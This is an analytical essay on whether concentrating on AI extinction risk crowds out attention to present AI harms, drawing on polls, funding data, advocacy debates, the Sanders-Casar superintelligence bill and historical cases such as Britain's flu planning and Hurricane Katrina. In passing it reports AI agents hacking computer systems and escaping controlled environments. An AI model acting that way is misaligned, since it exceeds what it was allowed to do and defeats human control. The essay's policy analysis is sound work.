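Events in 2026 look worse for people worried about present harms. Over the summer, the news that swarms of AI agents had hacked into computer systems made a few headlines. There was far more coverage in September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. According to Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, talk of extinction spread further than even experienced commentators would have predicted.

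This supports Richards's premise that people notice and remember extinction. It is much weaker evidence of crowding out, because the hacks had already come to light and attracted little attention before Coxon resigned. A simpler explanation is that hacks are in the news every day and these caused no known harm to ordinary people. The resignation may even have introduced some readers to the hacks.

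The September coverage also hasn't made AI a leading public priority. When asked Gallup's regular open question about the country's most important problem, only about half a per cent of Americans name AI or advancing technology (Gallup, 2026). In February 2026, 29 per cent named government and poor leadership and 20 per cent named immigration, according to Gallup's *Government Still Leads as Nation's Top Problem*. In late October, weeks after Coxon's resignation, the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran led voters' priorities for the midterm elections, according to *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026).

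People can worry about AI without ranking it as the top risk. In Saad's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (2026), 27 per cent of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. This worry about a present harm grew while extinction warnings were spreading, although improvements in AI could easily have caused both trends.

The Gallup question makes people choose between problems, so it comes closer than separate ratings to testing whether concerns compete for limited attention. Only half a per cent chose AI, so it can hardly have pushed other national problems off the public's list. But the same figure makes Richards's narrower fear more plausible. If politicians give AI little time because few voters put it first, extinction and mortgage bias have to compete for that time.

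### Political agendas

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, tried to turn the critics' complaint into a proper argument. In their reconstruction, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI. These effects distract from present harms. For each effect, they ask whether it is happening, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

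They find most of the links unsupported. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, but the success of ChatGPT explains that more simply than fear of extinction does. Executives also dominate policy debates about tobacco and energy, even though they usually play down the risks there. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest AI models.

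The veto is weaker evidence than it looks, because lawmakers had already spent time on the bill. Swoboda and colleagues show that critics haven't proved that attention to one risk takes attention from others, but they don't show that this never happens. They accept that there may be some trade-offs. For example, a regulator worried about bias might prioritize cleaning up training data, which could do little against an existential threat. One author works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, so critics may want to check the paper's reasoning closely.

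Swoboda and colleagues rely partly on indicators that Grunewald gathered in 2023, after prominent warnings about extinction that spring. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. The British government's AI Safety Summit in November fits the critics' account better, because three of its four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said that other international processes and national governments were better placed to handle the rest.

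Grunewald also estimated how Google searches for existential risk from AI affected searches for other topics. A rise of one standard deviation in searches for existential risk went with a fall of 0.3 in searches for copyright and a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. If the estimate is right, interest in existential risk crowded out some searches for copyright, though these still rose overall. But the calculation assumes that no hidden cause affected both kinds of search, and Grunewald considered it weak evidence.

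Some politicians have heard the warnings and explicitly chosen other priorities. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears about AI exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues.

None of this directly tests what Richards said about politicians' memories. To test it, a researcher could brief half of a group of legislators on present harms and give the other half the same briefing with extinction added, then ask them all a week later what they remembered and what they planned to work on. The researcher could also record how long each group was willing to talk about AI, since his argument depends on this time being fixed. A separate question is whether people lose allies or credibility by warning about extinction.

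### Funding

Critics make the claim about money as confidently as the claim about politics, but with even less evidence. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) point out that Open Philanthropy had directed $336 million to AI safety research, and that one of its fellowships placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later helped lead the US Senate's work on AI policy. These examples show that people worried about existential risk have money and access, but not that anyone working on present harms lost either.

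Loi and colleagues have a better argument about exclusive focus. They think work on present harms and work on long-term risks could inform each other, but not if funders treat extinction as categorically more important, because those funders would put it ahead of present harms every time the two compete. This is true of a funder who gives extinction absolute priority, but not of one who ranks it first and moves on to other problems when returns diminish.

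The early figures Grunewald collected show no collapse in funding for work on AI's present harms. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League a five-year grant of $570,000 in 2021 and a three-year grant of $1.33 million in August 2023, nearly four times as much per year. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for such work. But grants can take many months to arrange, so the 2023 decisions may have come too soon to reflect that spring's warnings. They also came well before the largest increases in spending on AI safety.

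A single organisation can decide to give one risk more attention and others less, as 80,000 Hours did when it turned to AGI. But a funder whose donors give more, as Coefficient Giving's recently did, can increase its funding for several causes at once.

To tell whether AI safety takes money from other risks across philanthropy as a whole, a researcher would have to know where that money would otherwise have gone. If someone who made a fortune from AI shares and now funds alignment research would otherwise have paid for vaccines, work on another risk has lost money, but it has lost nothing if they would have spent the money on an opera house or a yacht.

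## Whether excluding other concerns weakens work on the chosen risk

People who dismiss every risk but one could weaken their own work on it by losing allies, expertise and credibility, or by frightening others into making the danger worse. AI safety is a good test case because its advocates have argued for years about how much to care about the other harms AI causes.

### A narrow message and a narrow view

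People can keep their message narrow, by talking in public about one risk or making one demand, without having the narrow view of what matters that defines exclusive focus.

*AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* defends the narrow message, arguing that AI safety advocates should campaign for treaties, control of computing power and anything else that reducing the risk requires, but keep quiet about immigration and the Middle East. It gives the example of an astronomer who finds an asteroid with a 50 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2035, and who keeps tweeting about zoning reform between television appearances. She may be right about zoning, but listeners will wonder how real the asteroid can be if she has time for other causes. Advocates could follow this advice and still think those causes matter a great deal.

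John Sherman, who runs a non-profit that warns the public about AI, is mainly concerned about extinction, but he wants campaigners to approach people who are worried about their children or about a data centre next door. "We have to take side roads to get to the destination," he says in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* ("normies" are ordinary people outside the field).

The self-defeat objection is that focusing exclusively on one risk weakens work on that risk. Most of the evidence concerns messages rather than the views people hold, so that evidence counts against exclusive focus only when people who hold this narrow view let it shape what they say and whom they work with.

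### Lost allies

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas recall that some of the most deeply felt criticism of the Future of Life Institute's 2023 pause letter came from researchers who were also trying to reduce the harm AI does to society. These researchers, often grouped as "AI ethics", objected that the letter neglected present harms. But they had their own reasons to want AI companies restrained, so it seems the letter could have gained their support.

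It is harder to say how much the academics' support would have helped. The companies did not pause, and a few more signatures might not have changed that.

Excluding other concerns may do more damage by losing ordinary supporters. In March 2026 Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, ran a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults. Participants read about different harms from AI, then reported how willing they were to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that human extinction came last, with a score of 14 out of 100. The post also notes that PauseAI, the largest international group campaigning on extinction from AI, drew about 300 people to its biggest protest, in London in February 2026.

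Coxon resigned seven months later, and Fortune (2026) reports that his post passed 100 million views within days, while Jan Leike's very similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had 6.1 million. This is weak evidence against the trial's result, because reading a post takes much less commitment than joining a campaign. One weakness of the trial is that it recorded only what people said they would do. It also compared one message with another, so it can't show whether someone who would march against job losses stays at home because others at the march are worried about extinction.

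### Lost expertise

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, ask how the field should decide which research belongs to it. They compare three imaginary versions of the field:

- In the Safe Scenario, research gets priority according to how much harm from AI it should prevent, whatever kind of harm that is.
- In the Catastrophic Scenario, only catastrophic harm from future systems counts.
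- In the Engineering Scenario, all harm counts, but only research that uses the methods of engineering qualifies.

Politicians use the same criteria to choose which experts to consult. In the Catastrophic Scenario, a specialist in biased algorithms would therefore have no place in a hearing on AI safety.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the second and third versions would prevent less harm, because each rules out some useful projects before anyone has compared them with the rest. They also think the line between catastrophic and ordinary harm is often artificial. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training data contained such material. Someone who learns to prevent the first may learn something about preventing the second.

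A field limited to future catastrophes would also treat similar work unequally. If two teams ran nearly the same experiment on a present-day model, only the team that claimed its results applied to future systems would count as doing AI safety. People who already accept the field's priorities are the most likely to make that claim. Companies could also exploit the narrow definition by talking about the safety of future systems while resisting rules for the products they sell now.

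Some readers will worry that work on catastrophe would lose priority in the broader field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that it would lose only its automatic priority. It would still come first if it prevented more harm than other work, though they suspect that it often wouldn't.

This comparison is less decisive than it looks because they define the Safe Scenario as the one in which people choose whatever should reduce harm most. That scenario is bound to do well if people judge correctly and all harm counts. Someone who cares only about catastrophe will instead ask whether the broader field would prevent more catastrophes.

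Whether a broader field helps with the chosen risk depends on how much knowledge carries over and how many people change subject, and nobody has measured either. Suppose 100 researchers work on catastrophic risk and 100 others join the field to work on present harms. If a tenth of what the newcomers learn also helps against catastrophe, the field has the equivalent of 110 researchers on catastrophic risk. But if 20 of the original 100 also switch to present harms, 80 are left, and the 120 people now working on present harms contribute the equivalent of 12, for a total of 92.

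*From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) describes a review by Kasirzadeh and Balint Gyevnar of 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety published up to November 2023. A very small fraction dealt explicitly with extinction, while about two-thirds proposed or tested practical ways to make systems safer. A definition of AI safety that covered only extinction would exclude most of the researchers who wrote these papers, along with their expertise.

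Still, the number of papers had grown steadily since 2016, even as talk of extinction spread. If the narrow definition was driving these researchers away, it had not stopped them from publishing. The more likely harm is that the two groups don't read each other's work, or that legislators hear from only one of them.

Some of the missing expertise may bear directly on loss of control. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty, 2025) points out that people influence society partly because it needs their labour. If AI replaced most of that labour, people could lose that influence without any AI system seizing power. Someone concerned only with human disempowerment would then have a reason to consult labour economists.

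### Lost credibility

Some AI safety experts say their field has a credibility problem. Transformer cites a survey in which 17 prominent experts named the community's biggest mistakes, and the main complaints were insularity and overly theoretical arguments. Richard Ngo, one of the 17, said that outsiders find it hard to know how far to trust the stated motives of people whose plans so often bring them power. Daniel Filan, another, said that if people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong".

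The reaction to the warnings of September 2026 shows this distrust. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people took this for a blunder or marketing. President Trump called the fear of AI destroying humanity a hoax, according to The Free Press Journal's *'Attempted Coup'*. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, accused effective altruists of trying to take control of AI away from ordinary Americans, and reminded readers that the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried had belonged to the movement.

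An interest in other problems probably would not have spared the field these attacks. Trump also said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong president, so he would probably have rejected rules about jobs or bias too. The suspicion of marketing arose because people at an AI company were describing their own product as deadly, and they could have drawn the same suspicion even if they had also mentioned climate change.

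Not everyone was hostile to the warnings. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". The heads of several leading AI companies publicly supported a slower pace. The warnings seem to have hardened opinion on both sides.

Kasirzadeh's argument about credibility applies more directly to exclusive focus. She thinks practical lawmakers become wary when AI safety sounds like science fiction, and that visible improvements to present systems could earn the trust needed for long-term work. The astronomer, instead, could lose credibility by showing interest in something other than asteroids. The two arguments are compatible, because making today's AI systems more reliable is obviously connected to AI risk, whereas zoning has no such connection to asteroids.

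### Alarm that speeds up the danger

Warnings about AI may have encouraged some people to build it. Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*, which warned that superintelligent AI could end humanity, helped motivate the founding of OpenAI, according to Transformer. Dario Amodei then left OpenAI and in 2021 co-founded Anthropic, which he presented as a company that put safety first. According to The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington*, Elon Musk has long put the chance of AI "going bad" at 10 to 20 per cent, and he founded xAI.

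Donors may have contributed too. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that over a decade they spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously. The spending produced a pool of talented people, some of whom joined the AI companies.

*Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* describes a camp whose members believe that someone will inevitably build superintelligence, and conclude that their own company or country should build it first. Each new company that reasons this way adds to the competition the others face.

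This is the most serious of the four charges, since a campaign that creates competing laboratories could do more harm than one that merely fails. But nobody knows how different the world would be without the warnings. Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010, four years before Bostrom's book, and the commercial rewards would have attracted others. Supporters of Anthropic can also point out that its chief executive has used his position to call for a global slowdown.

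It's also unclear how much of this is due to exclusive focus, since someone can raise the alarm about AI while caring about many other things. A narrow focus matters most when a founder decides whether to build. A founder worried only about misaligned AI might think the problem is solved if the most careful company wins the race. One who also worried about concentrated power would see that victory as a danger in itself, and would have a reason not to start the company.

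### The case for a broad movement

In October 2026, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who wrote AI as Normal Technology, argued for a different kind of AI safety. They believe the people warning of extinction are sincere but wrong, and that their warnings are counterproductive. They agree with those people that governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophes. In 2019, for example, an international report estimated that most countries could prepare adequately for pandemics for one or two dollars per person a year. At least 11 high-level panels had made recommendations on the subject since the 2009 flu pandemic, but governments never carried out most of them.

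Narayanan and Kapoor think AI amplifies such existing dangers, and they object to relabelling these dangers as "AI safety" problems for alignment researchers to solve. If they are right, much of the protection against AI has to come from people who already work on public health and computer security, and a movement that treats those fields as distractions is turning away the people it most needs.

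In their own example, however, governments mostly ignored the warnings about pandemics, even though these were sober, came from respected experts and had nothing to do with superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that voters reward politicians more for relief after a disaster than for preparation. If so, a calmer and broader AI safety movement would face the same obstacle.

Transformer makes the political case for including other concerns. A 2025 poll found existential risk at the bottom of the public's list of concerns about AI in every demographic group, while job losses, cyberattacks and mass surveillance ranked fairly high. On the other side, a network of political groups funded by investors and AI executives claims to have raised $140 million. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that safety advocates can't match the industry's money and influence unless they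 ally with groups that have their own power. He expects Congress to legislate on AI in any case, and thinks the organised groups that take part will shape the result.

Opposition to concentrated power might unite such groups. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* suggests that people who fear extinction and people who fear unaccountable corporations can share this opposition for different reasons, and proposes that some advocates go to unions, churches and town halls to find out whether they do. The alliance would be least stable where the two groups want different things. For example, a union might be satisfied with a deal that protected its members' jobs but did nothing about the race to superintelligence.

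### The case for a narrow demand

In 2023 the journalist Ezra Klein coined the phrase "everything-bagel liberalism" for the habit of loading a project with every worthy goal. One of his examples was a building for homeless people in San Francisco. Private donors paid for it, which freed the developers from many of the conditions attached to public money. They finished in about three years at under $400,000 a home, while similar projects commonly took about twice as long and cost nearly twice as much. Each condition on public money served a reasonable purpose, such as supporting small local firms, but together they reduced the number of homes built.

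Anton Leicht applies similar reasoning to AI politics in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*. A mass movement would have to draw on worries about jobs, the environment and big technology companies, since few people will march over a technical argument about loss of control. Those worries are easier to organise around, so they would gradually take over, leaving an "everything bagel" movement with little interest in preventing extinction.

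Leicht has two further objections. First, supporters commit themselves to specific demands, while the right policy on AI keeps changing. A movement founded on a pause at the level of GPT-4, a model from 2023, would already be campaigning for something unworkable. Second, politicians take public concern seriously because it looks spontaneous. In 2025, 99 senators voted to strike down a proposed ban on state AI laws, and Leicht credits this partly to genuine popular opposition. If wealthy safety funders had paid to organise that opposition, the ban's supporters could have dismissed it.

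That vote also shows how a narrow demand can bring together people with different concerns. The conservatives and progressives who opposed the ban did not have to agree on why AI was dangerous. Leicht makes the same point about the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united people with very different grievances behind one policy. Their alliance ended after they had won and no longer needed it.

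The campaign against landmines is a more encouraging precedent. Six organisations started the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. They called for a complete ban on mines designed to kill or injure people, but not on anti-vehicle mines or other weapons. More than a thousand groups eventually joined. In December 1997, 122 states signed a treaty banning the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of these antipersonnel mines.

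The campaign united a broad alliance behind a narrow demand. Its members kept working for refugees, disabled people and human rights, and none of them had to believe that landmines were the only weapon that mattered.

One success with landmines doesn't show that narrow campaigns usually work, or that one would work for AI. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, and several European countries began to withdraw in 2025 because they feared Russia. The treaty still saved many lives, since every country that gave up mines made its own fields safer. But a ban on superintelligence would achieve very little if the United States and China ignored it.

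### When adding causes wins support

The best-known experiment on bundling, however, found that packages of climate policies became more popular when they included affordable housing, a $15 minimum wage or a guaranteed job. Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes (2020) asked about 2,500 Americans to compare different packages. Because the elements varied at random between packages, the researchers could estimate each one's separate effect on support.

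This is consistent with Klein, who was writing about what happens after a policy is adopted, when every extra goal can slow the work down. A bundle might win more votes but deliver less per dollar.

Adding a cause can make new enemies, but it can also make none, or win support. Suppose a bill has four provisions, and 70 of 100 legislators find any given one acceptable. If their objections are independent and each legislator votes against a bill containing anything they dislike, about 24 will vote for the bill. If the same 30 legislators dislike every provision, 70 will still vote for it. Now suppose instead that 30 legislators want each provision badly enough to accept the other three. If those preferences are independent, about 76 will vote for the bill.

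The respondents in the climate experiment seem to have found the packages more appealing because of the added policies, but they had no party leaders to please, and no industry was advertising against the packages. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* argues that climate change ran into trouble in practice because fossil fuel companies spent decades presenting it as a left-wing cause, and activists helped them by taking up other left-wing causes. One commenter objected that about half the prospective voters of Reform UK, a right-wing British party, support climate action, so the political division is less complete than the essay implies.

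In *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch*, Leicht would like to see many specialised groups that disagree with one another in public, some allied with unions, some with Christian conservatives and some with national security officials. Each group could then have a narrow message while the field as a whole covered many concerns. At present outsiders treat AI safety organisations as a single bloc, so when one loses a fight, all of them suffer. Leicht thinks this happened after several of them backed the California bill on catastrophic risks that Governor Newsom vetoed. The plan works only if the groups really are independent, which is difficult while they depend on the same few funders.

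### A broad ban or a narrow one

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed in September 2026, is a current test of how much one bill can include. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar say the bill would permanently ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set rules, and commit the United States to seeking a worldwide ban. Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty".

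The bill prohibits a lot, but nearly all of it concerns dangerous AI, and its summary doesn't mention wages, bias or data centres. It therefore tests whether combining many strict measures loses votes, but not whether safety advocates gain by taking up other people's concerns.

Combining several measures in one proposal has already lost at least one potential supporter. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency, and he thinks a temporary pause lasting several years may be necessary. The Sanders-Casar proposal included both, but he opposed it in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) because it also included a permanent, unilateral ban.

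Another problem is that the bill defines superintelligence as any system that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. People who are happy with today's chatbots but afraid of superintelligence might reasonably vote against the bill.

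In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. Such a ban could appeal to people who agree on little else. The New York Times describes populists on both the left and right who want AI reined in. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that in September ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up pending bills on AI oversight. The members cited AI agents that had escaped from controlled environments, which a legislator can worry about without having an opinion on extinction.

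The narrower ban also targets AI self-improvement, which Christiano gave as his main reason for urgency. But AI companies already use AI to help with their research, so Congress would have to decide how much help counts as self-improvement. A law that allowed too much would leave the danger in place, while one that allowed too little would outlaw ordinary programming tools and bring back many of the opponents the narrower bill was meant to avoid.

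## What happened when institutions planned around one threat

Governments and health agencies have planned around one threat, and official inquiries have recorded some of the results in detail. None of these cases involved an existential risk, but they show how a narrow focus can affect budgets, training and equipment over several years.

Institutions can be narrow in two ways. They can have a single priority, giving one danger more money or attention than the rest, or a single planning scenario, using one imagined event, such as a flu pandemic that makes half the population ill, to decide what to buy and what to practise. An institution can be narrow in one way without the other, since a health ministry that puts pandemics first can still prepare for several kinds of pandemic, and a government that lists dozens of dangers may plan for only one form of each.

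### Britain's plan for influenza

From 2005 until Covid-19, the British government described pandemic influenza in its risk assessments as the most serious civil emergency facing the country. In 2018 officials told the new health secretary, Matt Hancock, that the chance of a flu pandemic was 3 per cent in any year, which is about 26 per cent over a decade. Their "reasonable worst case" was 750,000 deaths.

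Heather Hallett, a former judge, chairs the official inquiry into how Britain handled Covid-19. In her *Module 1 report* (2024), she accepted that it was understandable to put influenza first, but criticised planners for, in effect, excluding other possible pandemics.

The risk assessments did include a scenario for a new infectious disease other than flu. Planners based it on SARS, a coronavirus that killed 774 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003, and by 2019 they were assuming that basic contact tracing would control such an outbreak. The two scenarios differed enormously in size:

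| Risk assessment | Deaths in the flu scenario | Deaths in the scenario for another new disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

Covid-19 fell between the small and large outbreaks that the UK had planned for, with more than 225,000 deaths there by June 2023. For small outbreaks, England had four new treatment centres for dangerous airborne infections, with two beds each. The plans for small outbreaks also included testing, tracing and isolation. Planners for large outbreaks gave these measures little thought because they believed that nobody could stop a pandemic virus from spreading, so they prepared mainly to cope with the sick and the dead. They expected half the population to fall ill and up to 2.5 per cent of those people to die, which would have meant 837,500 deaths in 2020.

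Officials had several chances to notice the gap. In February 2016 Exercise Alice simulated an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, with 50 cases and about 650 contacts to trace. At that rate, 1,000 new cases a day would mean 13,000 new contacts a day. The exercise led to a request for a briefing on South Korea, which had quarantined about 17,000 people during a MERS outbreak the year before, but nobody produced the briefing. The health department also suspended its work on how East Asian countries used quarantine, as part of a "workload prioritisation exercise". In October 2016 more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a simulated flu pandemic. The simulation began in the seventh week of the outbreak, too late for anyone to practise stopping the virus.

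When Covid-19 came, the government abandoned its pandemic strategy, which it hadn't updated since 2011, and improvised a lockdown. No one had worked out in advance what a lockdown would do to the rest of society. The lockdown contributed to a 25 per cent fall in national output between February and April 2020, and the Treasury had no economic plan for a pandemic. In July 2019 the government's chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, had warned that the risk assessments didn't properly capture how one risk can contribute to another. The neglect objection applies here because each risk had its own entry, and the effects of one emergency on the others were largely missing.

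It is less clear how much of the failure came from putting flu first. Hancock told the inquiry that planning for flu instead of a coronavirus was a much smaller error than believing that nobody could stop the spread. He had a motive to blame the strategy, since he had been responsible for it for 18 months before the pandemic. But Britain would also have had no way to test and trace on a large scale if a severe new flu had arrived. That suggests imagining a pandemic in only one form did more harm than ranking flu above other diseases. Other causes had little to do with either decision. Hospitals were already running close to capacity, and the health of the poorest people was getting worse.

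South Korea and Taiwan had built up testing and isolation after earlier outbreaks, and at first they contained Covid-19 much better than Britain did. They had prepared for coronaviruses and were partly lucky that one caused the next pandemic. But laboratories and contact tracers are useful against many diseases, so these preparations would probably have helped against a different virus too. The comparison can't show how many lives Britain would have saved by doing the same. Hallett concluded only that better preparation might have avoided some of the human and financial cost.

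Katharine Hammond, who ran the unit that produced the risk assessments, said the unit didn't have the capacity to plan for several versions of a pandemic. Hallett nevertheless recommended a wider range of scenarios for each risk. The government had added more general pandemic scenarios in 2022, but Hallett found no sign that the new assessment dealt with connections between risks.

### Terrorism and Hurricane Katrina

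After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States created the Department of Homeland Security and moved the federal disaster agency, FEMA, into it. GAO's *Homeland Security* (2005), an audit that Congress's watchdog completed seven weeks before Hurricane Katrina, found that almost three-quarters of the department's grant money for emergency workers that year was for programmes focused on terrorism. Twelve of the department's 15 planning scenarios were terrorist attacks.

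The same audit found that 30 of the 36 capabilities on the department's list, such as search and rescue, would be useful in any kind of disaster. Money for fighting terrorism could therefore also have prepared cities for floods, and some of it did. In 2004 the grants paid for $925 million of communications equipment that could be used in any emergency.

The focus on terrorism sometimes hindered preparation for natural disasters. *A Failure of Initiative*, a House of Representatives select committee's report on the response to Hurricane Katrina, describes how New Orleans asked for money to buy cheap flat-bottomed boats for police and firefighters to use in flood rescues, but was turned down. In Alabama, funding rules required almost all of about 50 training exercises a year to involve terrorism, although state officials thought natural disasters were much more likely. A former head of the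 grants office replied that local officials were misreading the rules, which allowed equipment for natural disasters if it would also be useful in an attack.

Katrina flooded New Orleans in August 2005. According to *Hurricane Katrina*, a Senate committee report, more than 1,500 people died, and tens of thousands went without basic necessities for almost a week. About 500 of FEMA's roughly 2,500 posts were vacant, and eight of its ten regional directors were serving temporarily. Its national response teams had lost their training funding after 2002. In April 2005, the president of the National Emergency Management Association had told Congress that if the country stayed on its current course, it would fail to handle a bad hurricane season within five years.

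According to WUNC's *Report Slams Homeland Response to Katrina* (2006), the Department of Homeland Security's own inspector general blamed the focus on terrorism, along with poor communication and coordination. But the House committee noted that FEMA's response was in some respects its largest ever, which suggests that the storm might have overwhelmed even a well-prepared agency. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says to Scrap FEMA* reports that Senate investigators also criticised the design of the levees and officials at every level who underestimated the storm.

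The reasons for FEMA's decline are also disputed. Its director, Michael Brown, said that the department had permanently cut FEMA's operating budget by 14.8 per cent. The department answered that most of the money had gone with functions that were transferred elsewhere or had paid for setting up the new department. Many experienced staff were also reaching retirement age. So the priority on terrorism explains the refused boats and the narrow exercises well, and it explains some of FEMA's decline, but it doesn't explain why the levees failed.

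The two largest terrorism grant programmes grew from about $130 million in 2001 to nearly $2 billion in 2005. Grants covering all kinds of hazard also grew, though more slowly, so terrorism did not simply take grant money away from other disasters. The conditions attached to the new money and the weakening of the agency that cities relied on may have hurt them more than any loss of grant money.

The department had begun to encourage more flexible use of its grants in 2005, before the storm. Its guidelines for 2006 went further, letting states spend one of the main terrorism grants on preparing for other catastrophes, provided the work also built capabilities related to terrorism.

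### Smallpox and HIV

The eradication of smallpox is probably the best example of concentrated effort succeeding. The World Health Organization (WHO) began an intensified campaign in 1967, when smallpox was still killing about two million people a year. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980. The campaign cost about $300 million.

Smallpox was unusually well suited to this approach. The virus infected only humans, so it couldn't return from an animal population. Nearly everyone who caught it developed a visible rash, so health workers could find cases. One dose of a cheap vaccine that survived tropical heat gave years of protection.

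The campaign's staff also changed their methods while keeping their goal. At first they tried to vaccinate almost everyone. In late 1966 William Foege, an American doctor in eastern Nigeria, didn't have enough vaccine for that, so his team traced each case and vaccinated the people nearby. Outbreaks stopped even though much of the population was still unvaccinated, and the campaign adopted the method elsewhere.

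Concentrating on smallpox did less for other health problems. In West and Central Africa, teams vaccinated children against measles as well as smallpox, but measles came back when they stopped. Still, the WHO drew on the smallpox campaign when it set up a programme in 1974 to vaccinate children against several diseases. Eradication also left people more vulnerable to a deliberate release of the virus, because countries stopped routine smallpox vaccination and most younger people now have no immunity.

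HIV programmes are a better test of whether work on one disease harms work on others, because they run for decades in clinics that also treat other patients. The largest is PEPFAR, which President George W. Bush announced in 2003.

*HIV Development Assistance and Adult Mortality in Africa* (Bendavid et al., 2012) compared nine countries on which PEPFAR concentrated with 18 other African countries. Between 2004 and 2008, adults' odds of dying from any cause were about 16 per cent lower in the PEPFAR countries, after adjusting for other differences (95 per cent interval 1 to 28 per cent). This figure includes deaths from HIV, so it doesn't show that PEPFAR helped people with other diseases, but it suggests that any harm to other adult patients was smaller than the benefit to people with HIV. The study covered only adults.

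In *HIV Donor Funding Has Both Boosted and Curbed the Delivery of Different Non-HIV Health Services in Sub-Saharan Africa*, the health economist Karen Grépin (2012) found that HIV aid from all donors may have increased some services for pregnant women, such as blood tests. But in some countries it reduced childhood vaccination, especially where health workers were scarcest. Laboratories that test blood for HIV can also run other tests, but nurses who move to HIV clinics are no longer available to vaccinate children.

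These studies compare countries that differed in many ways besides HIV funding, so neither proves what would have happened without it. Together they suggest that concentrating on HIV saved many lives but did some harm to other patients. They also support the worry about the Copenhagen Consensus list, which put HIV far above basic health services. A donor could reduce the harm by also paying to train extra nurses, even if this made the HIV programme look less cost-effective against HIV alone.

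### Putting food, climate or nature first

Most policies on food, water and climate have no single outcome for an inquiry to investigate, so researchers use scenarios to compare them. The best-known comparison is the "nexus assessment" by IPBES, an intergovernmental body that reviews the science of biodiversity. IPBES's *Tackle Together Five Interlinked Global Crises* (2024) presents the assessment's findings on biodiversity, water, food, health and climate change.

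The assessment analysed 186 scenarios from earlier studies and sorted them into broad types, according to Oppla, a European website about nature-based solutions. In the "food first" scenarios, farmers produce more and people are better nourished, but biodiversity, water and the climate suffer. Scenarios that put climate first can harm biodiversity and food production, because crops grown for fuel and forests planted to absorb carbon compete with farms and wild habitats for land. Scenarios that put conservation first are good for wildlife, but people can't farm the land set aside for nature.

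Carbon Brief's *IPBES nexus report* says that two types of scenario that treat the five problems together have positive long-term outcomes for all five. But if current trends continue, the world will miss its goals for biodiversity, climate and health.

These results show that a policy that looks good for food alone can look much worse once someone counts its other effects. They are weaker evidence that coordination itself produces the better results, because in the two successful types of scenario people also eat healthier diets, waste less food and use less water, and the benefits of economic growth are more evenly shared. A food-first policy would probably do less damage under those conditions. To isolate the effect of coordination, researchers would have to give every type of scenario the same diets, consumption and budget, then change only how governments set their priorities.

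The scenarios also don't show what a government with limited money should do first. A food ministry could use them to count the harm that fertiliser does to rivers, and still conclude that its next million should go to farming. And the types of scenario that put one goal first are not the worst, because in another type, weak environmental regulation makes biodiversity, food, health and the climate all worse.

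### Warnings that brought too little money

Pandemic preparedness has also had the opposite problem, with governments failing to pay for it even when experts agree that the threat is serious. The 2019 international report that put the price of adequate preparation at one or two dollars per person a year also warned that a respiratory virus could kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5 per cent of the world economy. Covid-19 began within months and has since killed about 22 million people, by one estimate. Even then, governments and donors provided only a fraction of the money experts said was needed.

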